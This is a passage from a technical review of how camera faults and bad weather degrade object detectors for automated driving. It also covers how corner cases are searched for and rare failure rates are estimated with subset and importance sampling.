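The test images come from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded in Karlsruhe. Four of the detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a variant called ResNet50) use one camera, and Ceccarelli and Secci retrained them without the 480 test images. DSGN and Disp R-CNN use a stereo pair of cameras. They ran with their published weights on 500 image pairs in which only one camera had failed.

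The table gives AP in percent for cars at a minimum IoU of 0.7. For the stereo detectors, AP measures boxes in the image, not positions in space. Where the library has several versions of a failure, "worst" is the lowest score among them.

| Failure | FastBox | SqueezeDet | SqueezeDet+ | ResNet50 | DSGN | Disp R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 86 | 89 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Dirt, worst of 36 | 78 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 88 | 89 |
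| Broken lens, worst of 16 | 68 | 69 | 72 | 60 | 87 | 81 |
| Rain, average of 5 | 71 | 67 | 74 | 67 | 87 | 84 |
| Rain, worst of 5 | 38 | 33 | 41 | 21 | 81 | 71 |
| Chromatic aberration, weaker | 23 | 42 | 53 | 56 | 58 | 80 |
| Chromatic aberration, stronger, with blur | 1 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 29 | 38 |
| No colour filter | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 | about 87 | did not run |
| No demosaicing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | did not run | 89 |

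Several failures lowered AP only slightly. Banding reduced it by at most 4 points, from 88% to 84% for ResNet50, and 500 dead pixels, about 0.1% of a KITTI image, had the same effect on that detector. Flare was more serious and cut SqueezeDet+'s AP from 89% to 57%.

The choice of picture laid over the street scene can affect detection more than the type of failure. With ResNet50, AP in "rain" ranges from 21 to 87% depending on which of the five rain pictures the program uses, so a test with only one picture could have been misleading.

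### Which zeros are real

Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the zeros in the last row, and DSGN's failure to run, to a change in image size. To imitate missing demosaicing, the program splits each pixel into a block of four coloured ones, which doubles the width and height of the image. Disp R-CNN could handle the larger images, and its scores barely fell. The zeros therefore do not show that the detectors missed every car. The row is also no evidence about a real ISP failure, because a real RAW image has the same number of pixels as the finished one.

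The scores below 10% without a colour filter are also suspect. In this setting the program turns the image grey, and Disp R-CNN did not run, which suggests a problem with the file format. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested grey images, on a network that labels every pixel, and its accuracy hardly changed. But the four single-camera detectors had never trained on altered colours, so part of their drop in score may be real.

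The chromatic aberration scores seem more likely to reflect real detection errors, because they fall steadily as the fault gets stronger. They are hard to relate to a real lens because the study describes the aberration as two levels without reporting how many pixels separate the colours.

The same fault affected the stereo detectors' distance estimates more than their ability to detect objects. With the weaker aberration, Disp R-CNN still scored 80% for boxes in the image, but its AP for boxes in three-dimensional space fell from 58% to 2%. A stereo system calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 50 m away shifts by 20 pixels, and an error of 2 pixels changes the calculated distance to about 45 or 56 m. Colour fringes in only one of the images can easily cause such errors.

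Oddly, the stronger aberration raised this three-dimensional score to 9.09%. That is one eleventh, the score produced by averaging precision over 11 levels of recall when precision is 100% at the lowest level and zero at the rest. The paper describes an average over 40 levels, but the scoring program for this detector probably used 11. This may also explain why a black line down the middle of the image appeared to improve the same score by 5 points.

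All six detectors are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. However, the 2026 lens simulations showed that defocus also impairs two newer networks, Align DETR and YOLOv11x. The checks for unreadable inputs and scoring errors apply to any detector.

### Bad weather on a damaged sensor

Hsiang and Chen use physical units, so readers can judge whether a test condition is plausible. The table gives AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

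| Condition | City | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3 | 93.1 |
| Fog, visibility 200 m | 75.5 | 88.5 |
| Fog, visibility 50 m | 43.7 | 58.8 |
| Fog, visibility 20 m | 6.9 | 39.4 |
| Drops on the windscreen, rain of 20 mm/h | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| Drops on the windscreen, rain of 50 mm/h | 61.1 | 81.1 |
| Defective clusters of 2 × 2 pixels, 1% of the image | 77.8 | 93.3 |
| Defective clusters of 2 × 2 pixels, 15% of the image | 56.1 | 74.4 |

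A sensor with 15% defective pixels would be scrapped, so the detector's poor results at that level have little practical relevance. At 1%, still several times the share of very hot pixels in the sensor study described earlier, the detector performs about as well as on clean images. The fog results are more relevant to real driving because drivers do encounter 50 m visibility. At 20 m, most of the labelled vehicles may be invisible to any camera.

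The number of drops follows from the rainfall. Rain of 20 mm/h puts 200 cubic centimetres of water per hour on a flat area of 100 square centimetres, or about 17 drops per second if each drop is 1.83 mm wide. This calculation ignores the car's motion. Drops of this size fall at about 6.3 m/s according to the formula that Hsiang and Chen use, so at 100 km/h an upright pane would collect more than four times as many as a horizontal one. The simulated rain is probably too mild for a highway.

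They also combined fog, windscreen drops and pixel defects in pairs. A detector trained on clean images averaged 68.3% AP in the city on a set of clean images and single disturbances, but only 40.8% when pairs replaced the single ones. Some of that gap may come from severity, because the pairs use only strong disturbances and the average for single ones is close to what all levels together would give. To isolate the effect of combining two disturbances A and B, an engineer needs four versions of each scene at fixed severities:

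interaction = AP(A and B) − AP(A) − AP(B) + AP(clean).

A negative result means that the pair does more harm than the two separate losses added together.

### When a missed object changes the drive

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of their failure settings in the CARLA simulator, where a trained agent steered a car using one camera image of 384 by 160 pixels. The agent made 150 trips with each setting and 150 with a clean camera, about 80 hours of driving. Vehicles and pedestrians started from the same positions each time.

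The car had 4 collisions with the clean camera, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were the worst settings. Even with black images, the car completed some straight trips because nothing was in its way. Most collisions happened at turns, where the agent could no longer work out its path but could often still detect a vehicle directly ahead. In a few trips, the car stopped for another vehicle and never started again, which counts as a failed trip but not as a collision.

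Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two levels of testing more widely. They collected 38 types of image perturbation from the literature and tested 32 of them. At the component level, they measured the mean IoU of the labelling network SegFormer. At the system level, they counted how often a different network, DAVE-2, kept a car on the road in two simulators. The table shows averages over the five severity steps for perturbations that resemble camera effects.

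| Perturbation | Mean IoU | Trips completed, Udacity | Trips completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

Noise was very harmful to the labelling network but seldom stopped the car. Contrast and saturation changes harmed the network less but stopped the car more often. The table shows that an engineer cannot rank faults for a whole vehicle from component scores. However, the two networks had different tasks and training data, so it can't show how an error in one would affect the other. Completing a trip is also a crude measure, since in the Udacity simulator Gaussian noise raised the car's sideways jitter from 3% to 45% on completed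 trips.

Whether a late detection matters depends on speed. Suppose blur reduces the distance at which a detector first finds a pedestrian from 90 to 60 m. At 50 km/h, the car needs 28 m to stop, so it stops in time with or without the blur. At 100 km/h, it would stop in time without the blur, but with the blur it hits the pedestrian at about 64 km/h.

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by predicting where a known object will be in the next frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames at random, it misses five frames in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Camera faults rarely cause such random misses. A defocused lens blurs every frame, so a detector that misses a distant pedestrian once will probably miss them again, and a tracker cannot follow a pedestrian the detector has never found.

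A second sensor helps if the system can work without the first. In the stereo tests, flare in one camera had a limited effect on detection, but extreme brightness in one camera severely reduced it because both detectors need a usable image from each camera. Lidar can detect a parked truck when a camera can't, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this protection in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system that combines cameras with lidar. Their method, FADE, models 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. It normally injects one fault at a time, but it also injects pairs of faults that share a cause, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and blinds part of the lidar.

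FADE runs each traffic scenario with and without the fault. It attributes a safety violation to the fault only if the car breaks a safety rule in the faulty run and none in the clean one. The rules cover collisions, obstruction of other road users, speeding, red lights and failure to reach the destination. Tian and colleagues criticise Ceccarelli and Secci for not verifying causes in this way. The objection is fair for individual trips, but it hardly affects Ceccarelli and Secci's main result, because there were only 4 collisions in 150 clean trips.

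FADE's tests found safety violations in Apollo despite the lidar, and more than 60% of them also occurred on a real vehicle. Camera faults can therefore be dangerous even when a system combines sensors. But FADE searches for the fault settings that cause the most trouble, so its results don't measure how common such failures are.

### Training on generated faults

Developers can also add the generated images to a detector's training data. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018), Carlson, Skinner and colleagues varied chromatic aberration, blur, exposure, noise and colour cast in rendered street scenes. Detectors trained on the varied images performed better on real streets than those trained on the unaltered renderings. They aimed to make rendered images more useful for training, rather than to make a detector resistant to a particular fault.

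Whether such training also protects against other faults is something engineers can measure. Hsiang and Chen define robustness to a fault as AP with the fault divided by AP without it. If G(A→B) is the gain in robustness to fault B from training on fault A, the overlap between the two is

½ × [ G(A→B) / G(B→B) + G(B→A) / G(A→A) ],

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose training on noise raises robustness to noise by 0.10 and to blur by 0.02, while training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.08 and to noise by 0.03. The overlap is ½ × (0.25 + 0.30), or about 0.28, so most of the benefit does not carry over.

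They used this score to reduce nine disturbances to three: fog, windscreen drops and clusters of 2 × 2 defective pixels. Training on the three took 4.7 hours instead of 73. On a separate test with hot pixels, single defects and clusters of several sizes, the city detector trained on the three reached 77.4% AP, compared with 76.4% when trained on all nine. Training on one kind of pixel defect thus seems to protect the detector against similar ones.

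It covers combinations less well, as the Hsiang and Chen results in the table show (AP in percent).

| Training images | City, single | City, pairs | Highway, single | Highway, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 68.3 | 40.8 | 82.7 | 61.4 |
| Nine disturbances, separately | 74.1 | 57.0 | 88.5 | 69.2 |
| Three disturbances, separately | 75.2 | 54.7 | 89.6 | 67.5 |
| Three disturbances, in pairs | 74.1 | 59.7 | 86.1 | 72.3 |

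Training on separate disturbances recovers much of the performance lost on pairs of disturbances, and training on the pairs themselves adds about another 5 points. On the highway, training on pairs lowers performance on single disturbances by 3.5 points.

Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the gains from training on perturbed images carry over to simulated weather. After one further round of this training, the mean IoU of SegFormer rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. The perturbations they tested include simple fog and snow filters, so the weather was not entirely new to the network. The extra images also showed a new street, and accuracy in clear weather rose from 0.66 to 0.72. Without a network retrained on clean images of that street for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

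The largest reported gain for the driving network is from 5 to 85% of trips completed under a dark sky. The 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, since the other results fit a test on 14 roads, and 7 failures on 14 roads would mean 50% completed. The gains under the two night skies, from 21 to 78%, are consistent with the failure counts. Retraining also made the steering less steady in most conditions.

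Training on a type of fault does not guarantee good performance on it either. The agent that Ceccarelli and Secci tested in CARLA had trained on blurred and noisy images, yet blur and noise were among the settings where it performed worst. The test blur spanned 12 pixels in an image only 384 pixels wide, which may have been far stronger than any blur in its training images.

In Hsiang and Chen's study, the gains were smaller on real photographs than in simulation. Training on the three disturbances raised the city detector's AP from 44.2 to 45.8% on 491 photographs of fog, haze, rain and storms. When what appear to be 800 real daytime photographs were added to both training sets, the disturbances raised AP from 52.8 to 56.6%. Adding the real photographs without the disturbances raised AP by 8.5 points, although these photographs showed only clear weather.

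## How are the hardest cases found and a failure rate estimated?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the conditions in advance, but a camera model has far more combinations of settings than anyone could pick by hand. Suppose an engineer varies eight settings (light level, sensor temperature, focus, exposure time, gain, rain, dirt and pixel defects) and tries five values of each. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 versions of every scene. At 20 images per second, the detector needs about 5.4 hours to process one scene and 226 days to process 1,000.

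### Grids, pairs, random tests and guided search

A full grid of n values for each of d settings needs nᵈ tests, so using ten values instead of five would mean 100 million versions of each scene. A grid also wastes tests on settings that don't matter. If dirt has no effect on the detector, the 390,625 versions amount to only 78,125 different tests, each repeated five times.

Combinatorial coverage requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Eight settings with five values each have 700 such pairs, and one test covers 28 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. In practice, a few dozen are enough. But some failures occur only when three conditions coincide, such as a hot sensor, weak light and poor focus. Any three settings have 125 combinations of values, and 40 tests cover at most 40 of them.

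Random sampling works equally well however many settings are varied. If failures occupy 1% of the space of settings, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they occupy 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 tests to have the same chance.

Guided search uses each result to choose the next test. For example, if a warmer sensor lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.7 and more dirt leaves it at 0.9, the program makes the sensor warmer still. Guided search often finds a failure in far fewer tests than unguided search. But it can get stuck where every small change makes detection easier, even though a large change would reveal a worse failure.

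### Keeping the search physically possible

Without limits on the settings, a guided search soon produces a black or completely noisy image, in which any detector fails. Each one therefore needs a range taken from the camera's specifications or from measurements. The engineer also has to check that the labelled object is still visible.

Even when every setting is within its range, the combination may be impossible. In the earlier example, a sensor at 85 °C collects 102 dark electrons in a 20 ms exposure. In bright sunlight, the camera might expose for only 1 ms and collect about 5. A search that varies light and noise independently would add night-time noise to a midday scene and report a failure that no working camera could produce.

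The program can avoid this by calculating dependent settings instead of searching over them. If the exposure controller sets exposure time and gain, six free settings remain, and the grid shrinks from 390,625 versions to 15,625. The program has to run the controller over several frames because a real camera can briefly have the wrong exposure, for instance at the end of a tunnel. A rule banning long exposures in bright light would exclude this corner case.

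Other settings are related only by probability. A sensor is more likely to be hot on a summer afternoon, but it can also be hot in the dark. Spencer (2020) describes such relationships with a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each setting for every combination of the settings it depends on. A program can then draw realistic combinations, for example by choosing the season and time of day first, then the light and temperature. Spencer used such a network to generate tests for driving software in two traffic scenarios.

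### Searching for failures in fog

*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines a physical sensor model with a guided search in the driving simulator CARLA. SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) concerns dangers that arise without a broken part, such as a sensor whose range is too short in fog. The physical model covers lidar, while the camera images come from CARLA, whose fog is a visual effect.

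The lidar model calculates how much laser light each object returns. In fog with 30 m visibility, an object 30 m away returns 1/400 of the light it would in clear air. The fog also reflects light, and if its reflection is stronger than the object's, the simulated lidar records a point in the fog instead of one on the object.

Before the search, the group used this model to identify five situations that cause accidents in fog: a slower vehicle ahead, standing water on the road, small road users, tall vehicles and slopes. The search then uses simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse so that it does not get stuck:

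1. Build a scenario from one or more of the five situations, with a new route for the car.
2. Run it and calculate a score.
3. Add a road user, change a road user's type or speed, or change the height of the sun or the amount of water on the road.
4. Run the changed scenario. If it is a corner case, save it and start again with a new scenario.
5. Otherwise, keep the change if it lowers the score. If it raises the score, keep it only with a certain probability.
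6. Reduce that probability over time and repeat from step 3.

The score is

O = −[ c₁ × (false alarms + missed objects + fog frames) / frames + c₂ / d ],

where "fog frames" are those in which another road user is inside the zone of false fog points around the car, and d is the smallest distance between the car and another road user. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each part. A lower score means more perception errors or a closer encounter.

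In standard simulated annealing, the program keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T, called the temperature, falls during the search. If Δ is 0.5, the probability is 61% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 0.1. The paper prints two versions of this rule, and neither matches the standard one. The version in the main text is probably a misprint, because it would make the program accept every change for the worse.

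In one search, the program added a vehicle ahead of the car, changed noon to night, slowed the vehicle down and finally replaced it with a smaller model. The car failed to recognise the smaller vehicle and hit it. The change to night had made recognition harder for the camera.

Li and colleagues searched for corner cases in Baidu's driving system Apollo and compared their search with DriveFuzz, an earlier program that mutates traffic scenarios. They ran 100 simulations with each method in the same fog, repeated the comparison three times, and checked every corner case by hand. Their search found about four times as many corner cases as DriveFuzz.

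The comparison does not show how much of this advantage comes from simulated annealing, because the new search also started with five situations the group already knew to be dangerous in fog and could change the type of vehicle, which DriveFuzz could not. A comparison with a random score does show that the chosen score helped. Some of the failures had little to do with sensors. In one of the six examples the group describes in detail, the car misjudged its own lane.

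The lidar model had a large effect in a separate test of eight fixed scenarios, each run ten times. At a visibility of 50 m, the driving program InterFuser passed 76.3% of the runs with CARLA's usual lidar and 50% with the new model. With 80 runs per lidar model, the difference is too large to be chance. A search that leaves out the lidar's physical limits can therefore miss many failures, and the same is probably true of cameras.

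An engineer could search for camera faults in a similar way by varying temperature, focus or exposure in step 3 instead, and using the detector's confidence in a labelled object as the score.

### From failures to a failure rate

As with FADE, the number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate. Li and colleagues set visibility to 30 m in every scenario and steered the search towards accidents, so the share of accidents among their simulations depends on the search as well as on the car. *Plane and Sample* (2021) raises this objection to failure searches in general. It also notes that the alternative, a representative set of scenarios, is difficult to build because engineers seldom know how often particular events occur.

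Failure rates have to be estimated separately from average performance, because systems with similar averages can fail at different rates. Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues compared two programs that steer a simulated racing car from its images in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. The programs' average scores were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but one failed badly (a score below 150) in about 25 of every million runs, and the other in about 9.5.

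To calculate a failure rate, an engineer divides operating conditions into groups that do not overlap and together cover everything, then adds up

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | condition) × P(condition).

The table gives an invented example.

| Condition | Share of frames | Failure rate in this condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 94.9% | 0.001% | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Night, cool sensor | 5% | 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
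| Night, hot sensor | 0.1% | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | | about 11 × 10⁻⁵ |

Night driving with a hot sensor contributes as much to the total failure rate as all other night driving, although it is 50 times rarer. A search would rank it as the worst condition, but improving the detector for ordinary nights could reduce the total just as much.

A rate per frame can be misleading because failures come in clusters. At 30 frames per second, a contribution of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to that rate averages 5.4 failed frames per hour. But if those failures happen only when the sensor is hot and the street is dark, and that lasts six minutes in 100 hours of driving, all 540 failed frames fall within those six minutes. A rate per drive or per pedestrian encountered would describe the danger better.

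### Where the condition probabilities come from

Vehicles can log sensor temperature, exposure time and gain, which together show how often a hot sensor operates in weak light. Weather records can show how often rain and fog occur. The frequency of focus errors is harder to estimate because cameras do not normally measure their own blur, so engineers have to rely on production tolerances and on cameras returned for repair. A new vehicle model has no data on ageing because none of its vehicles are old yet.

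Rare conditions also have few entries in the log. Suppose 10 of 10,000 logged drives include a hot sensor at night. The best estimate is 0.1% of drives, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18%. If no logged drive had included the condition, its true share could still be as high as 0.03%. These figures assume that the logged cars are typical, so logs from Norway would be of little use for estimating how hot cameras get in Arizona.

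This uncertainty carries over to the failure rate. If the share of frames with a hot sensor at night could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.5%, the total failure rate in the example ranges from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 31 × 10⁻⁵. Further detector tests would not narrow that range. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of conditions is known, and Spencer acknowledges that the quality of the assumptions limits the results. The condition probabilities may well be the weakest part of the calculation for camera faults, since Ceccarelli and Secci could not find reliable data on how often each of their 26 failures occurs.

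### Subset sampling

Once the distribution of conditions is settled, the simplest way to estimate a failure rate p is to draw N random conditions from it and count the failures. The relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√[ (1 − p) / (N × p) ].

Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 10% requires one million tests, according to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015). Almost all of these tests would end without a failure and would not show how close the system came to one.

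Subset sampling, or subset simulation, uses the near misses. It needs a continuous score, such as the detector's confidence in a labelled pedestrian. Suppose failure means a confidence below 0.3. The method defines easier events F₁, F₂ and F₃ with higher confidence limits, so that each event contains the next. The failure rate is then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F | F₃).

If each of the four factors is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁴. The engineer doesn't need to know the limits beforehand, because the program sets each one so that the worst 10% of the current samples fall below it. The confidence limits in this table are invented.

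| Level | Confidence below | Share of the previous level | Estimated rate so far | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 900 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 900 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 900 |

At level 1, the program tests 1,000 random conditions and keeps the worst 100, which all have a confidence below 0.81. It then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly makes small random changes to an existing sample, to generate 900 more samples that are also below 0.81 but otherwise follow the original distribution.

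In Zuev's version, the program first converts each setting so that its values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It always accepts a change towards a more common value, and accepts a change towards a rarer one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two probability densities. For a change from 2.0 to 2.3, that probability is 52%. The program then runs the detector on the changed condition. If the confidence is still below 0.81, the changed condition becomes the next sample; otherwise, the old one is repeated. The acceptance rule keeps the samples realistic, whereas a plain search would move to ever more extreme settings.

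The total is 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 tests. If the samples were independent, the squared relative error of each level would be (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The four levels add up to 0.036, which means a relative error of 19%. For the same precision, plain sampling needs

(1 − 10⁻⁴) / (10⁻⁴ × 0.036),

or about 278,000 tests, which is 75 times as many.

In practice the advantage is smaller because each sample in a chain resembles the one before. Suppose the samples at levels 2 to 4 give only as much information as a third as many independent samples. The squared relative error then rises to 0.009 + 3 × 0.027 = 0.09, which is a relative error of 30%. Plain sampling would need about 111,000 tests to reach the same error, so the advantage falls from 75-fold to 30-fold.

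Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation to estimate how often buildings and bridges would fail in earthquakes. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), the idea comes from a much older technique called multilevel splitting. Chip designers have also adopted subset simulation. *Fast Statistical Analysis of Rare Failure Events for SRAM Circuits* applies it to memory circuits and adds a way to calculate confidence intervals for correlated samples.

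### Small steps between images

A collection of street images has no obvious small step from one picture to the next, unlike temperature, which can change by one degree. *Efficient statistical validation of machine learning systems for autonomous driving* (Shi, Alawieh and colleagues, 2016) uses graph mapping to address this. Such a method generally treats each image as a point in a network and places similar images close together. The Markov chain can then move from an image that the detector nearly missed to a similar one that it may miss completely.

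A later chapter by Yu and colleagues combines the method with circuit-based images and cites techniques for arranging objects by similarity and for quickly finding a point's neighbours. If the arrangement places images together that look alike to a person but get different responses from the detector, each step is little better than a random draw, and the chain will seldom reach a harder image.

Shi and colleagues report that their SUS algorithm ran 15.2 times as fast as plain sampling, and the later chapter gives the same figure. The speed-up grows as failures become rarer. With 1,000 independent samples per level, subset sampling is about 13 times as fast as plain sampling at a failure rate of 10⁻³ and 75 times as fast at 10⁻⁴. A speed-up of 15 therefore corresponds to a failure rate slightly below 10⁻³, or to a lower rate if the samples are correlated.

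A fixed image collection also limits how low a failure rate can be estimated. If the true rate is one in a million, a collection of 100,000 images will usually contain no failures for the program to find, whatever search method it uses. Yu and Li's learned generator can enlarge a collection, but any errors in the generated images carry over to the estimated rate.

### Importance sampling

Another way to save tests is to sample the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. If a condition x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure under that condition counts with the weight

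w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests.

In the earlier example, 0.1% of frames come from a hot sensor at night, and the detector fails on 5% of them. Suppose half of 10,000 tests use this condition. The detector then fails in about 250 of them, and each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. Together these failures add 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimated failure rate, with a relative error of about 6%. In 10,000 tests drawn at natural frequencies, the condition would appear about ten times and would most likely cause no failure.

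The other 5,000 tests cover day and ordinary night driving, where each failure has a weight of about 2. At the rates in the table, there is about a three in four chance that these tests produce no failures, which leaves the estimate at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the true total. A single failure raises it to about 25 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the true total. The tests therefore measure failures with hot sensors much better than they measure the overall rate. Also testing ordinary nights more often would fix this.

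Beck and Zuev (2015) warn in *Rare Event Simulation* that widely varying weights give a very poor estimate. They also show that the ideal test distribution contains only failures, in their natural proportions. A single sample from it would give the exact failure rate, but constructing it requires already knowing that rate. Engineers therefore have to approximate the distribution, and a failure search can supply the examples they need.

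### Traffic signs in noise

Deep Importance Sampling uses a neural network to approximate the failure region. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tested it on MicronNet, a network that classifies German traffic signs with 98.7% accuracy. They took one correctly classified 32-by-32-pixel image of each type of sign, added Gaussian noise to every pixel, and counted a wrong classification as a failure.

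The method trains a small second network on 40,000 examples to separate MicronNet's failures from its successes. It then looks for the most probable noise pattern that this second network classifies as a failure. For Gaussian noise, that is the pattern closest to the original image. The method excludes the region beyond this pattern and searches for the next one. Finally, it draws new noise around all these patterns, runs MicronNet on the resulting images and weights the failures to estimate the failure rate.

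The table shows how many images each method needed for a relative error of 10%. The ratio is each method's estimate divided by the estimate from plain sampling. Deep-PrAE, a related method, calculates an upper bound on the failure rate.

| Method | Images, failure rate about 9 × 10⁻⁴ | Ratio | Images, failure rate about 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90,239 | 1 | 18,181,798 | 1 |
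| Deep Importance Sampling | 44,204 | 0.91 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 10.02 | 118,370 | 14.26 |

Deep Importance Sampling needs only 1/40 of the samples for the rarer failures, as claimed, but about half for the more common ones. If these counts exclude the 40,000 training examples, adding them would remove almost all of the saving for the more common failures.

The figure for plain sampling at the lower rate is too small. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, 18.2 million images contain about 36 failures, which gives a relative error of 17%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 50 million images, so the true saving could be larger than the table shows. But the reference rate is also less certain, so a ratio of 1.02 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

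The noise is independent in every pixel and does not come from a camera model, so neither rate applies to a vehicle. An engineer could use the same method with a distribution of temperatures, exposures and focus errors. Finding the most probable failures should then be easier, because the search would cover perhaps eight settings instead of 1,024 pixel values. The search over pixel values took 72 hours to find 100 patterns, and Arief and colleagues expect that many more exist.

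### When a method misses a failure region

A detector can fail in separate regions of the parameter space for unrelated reasons. For example, it might miss pedestrians at night when the sensor is hot, and traffic lights by day when a short exposure falls between two pulses of an LED. The detector's confidence falls gradually as the sensor warms, so subset sampling can use cases of progressively lower confidence to reach the failures. The LED appears either lit or dark in the image, so confidence drops suddenly and there are no intermediate cases to guide the sampling.

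If the dangerous combination of pulse and exposure occurs in 0.01% of conditions, the 1,000 samples at level 1 miss it 90% of the time. The later levels then explore only the hot-sensor region. Repeated runs would mostly agree on a rate that is too low, so agreement between runs does not prove that the estimate includes every failure region. Importance sampling has the same weakness if its test distribution leaves out one of the regions.

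An awkwardly shaped region can also make sampling difficult. Sinha and colleagues compared plain sampling and multilevel splitting with their own method, neural bridge sampling, which replaces the hard limits between levels with gradual penalties. It also uses the direction in which the score falls fastest, and a neural network that reshapes the space so that samples move through it more easily. The table shows the typical relative error, converted from the paper's squared errors.

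| Test | Failure rate | Plain | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematical function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Rocket landing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |

Multilevel splitting works well in the first two tests. In the third, the failure region has a very irregular shape, and multilevel splitting does worse than plain sampling with the same number of simulations. None of these tests involves camera faults, but detectors may well have irregular failure regions too.

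Newer methods try to cover several failure regions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling. According to the paper, too few samples at each level can make the estimate badly wrong.

A simpler precaution is to keep testing some ordinary conditions. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method from 2026 that draws some tests from a region where a statistical model predicts failures and the rest from normal operation. If half the tests come from normal operation, no test's weight can exceed 2, which limits how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate. The method then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In a simulated car-following test and a drone test, its bounds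 were tighter than those from plain sampling.

As DNV points out, the bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic. Ordinary tests can also miss an unknown failure region. If 5,000 of 10,000 tests are drawn from normal operation, those 5,000 have about a 61% chance of missing a region that causes failures in 10⁻⁴ of such tests. An engineer can check a search method before relying on it by adding an artificial failure, such as a detector that ignores every traffic light within a narrow range of exposure times, and seeing whether the method finds it.

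## How far can results from synthetic images be trusted?

Even a search that finds every failure in a simulation can give the wrong failure rate for the road, because a detector may respond differently to a simulated hot sensor than to a real one. The difference between results on synthetic and real images of the same conditions is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. If the simulation is too mild, it hides real failures and creates false confidence. If it contains errors of its own, it raises false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that no real camera would cause.

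### Four levels of check

The most basic check compares each component of the model with laboratory measurements. An engineer can cover the lens, heat the sensor to 85 °C and measure the dark current. This tests the model's formula for dark current but not how components affect each other. Heat also expands the lens mount, which can blur the image, and a test with the lens covered would not reveal this. An aluminium spacer 20 mm long grows by about 28 micrometres when it warms by 60 °C. At f/2, with pixels 3 micrometres wide, that shift would spread a point over a disc almost 5 pixels wide unless the lens design compensates for it.

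Comparing whole images catches such effects, provided the reference images are real. The hot images compared with the output of Yu and Li's learned generator came from another model. But an average over the whole image can hide errors in small, important objects. A pedestrian of 34 by 10 pixels fills 0.03% of an image of 1,280 by 960. If the simulation makes that pedestrian 50 brightness levels too faint, the average error per pixel rises by only 0.014 levels. In 2021, Elmquist and Negrut described how to quantify a sensor simulation's realism as a question that was still open.

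A third check is to run the detector on matched pairs of real and synthetic images and compare its outputs. This shows whether the remaining differences between the images affect that detector's output, but the result may not hold for other detectors, or for the same one after retraining. The outputs can also agree for different reasons. For example, the detector might identify a pedestrian by the legs in the real image but by an unnaturally sharp outline in the synthetic one.

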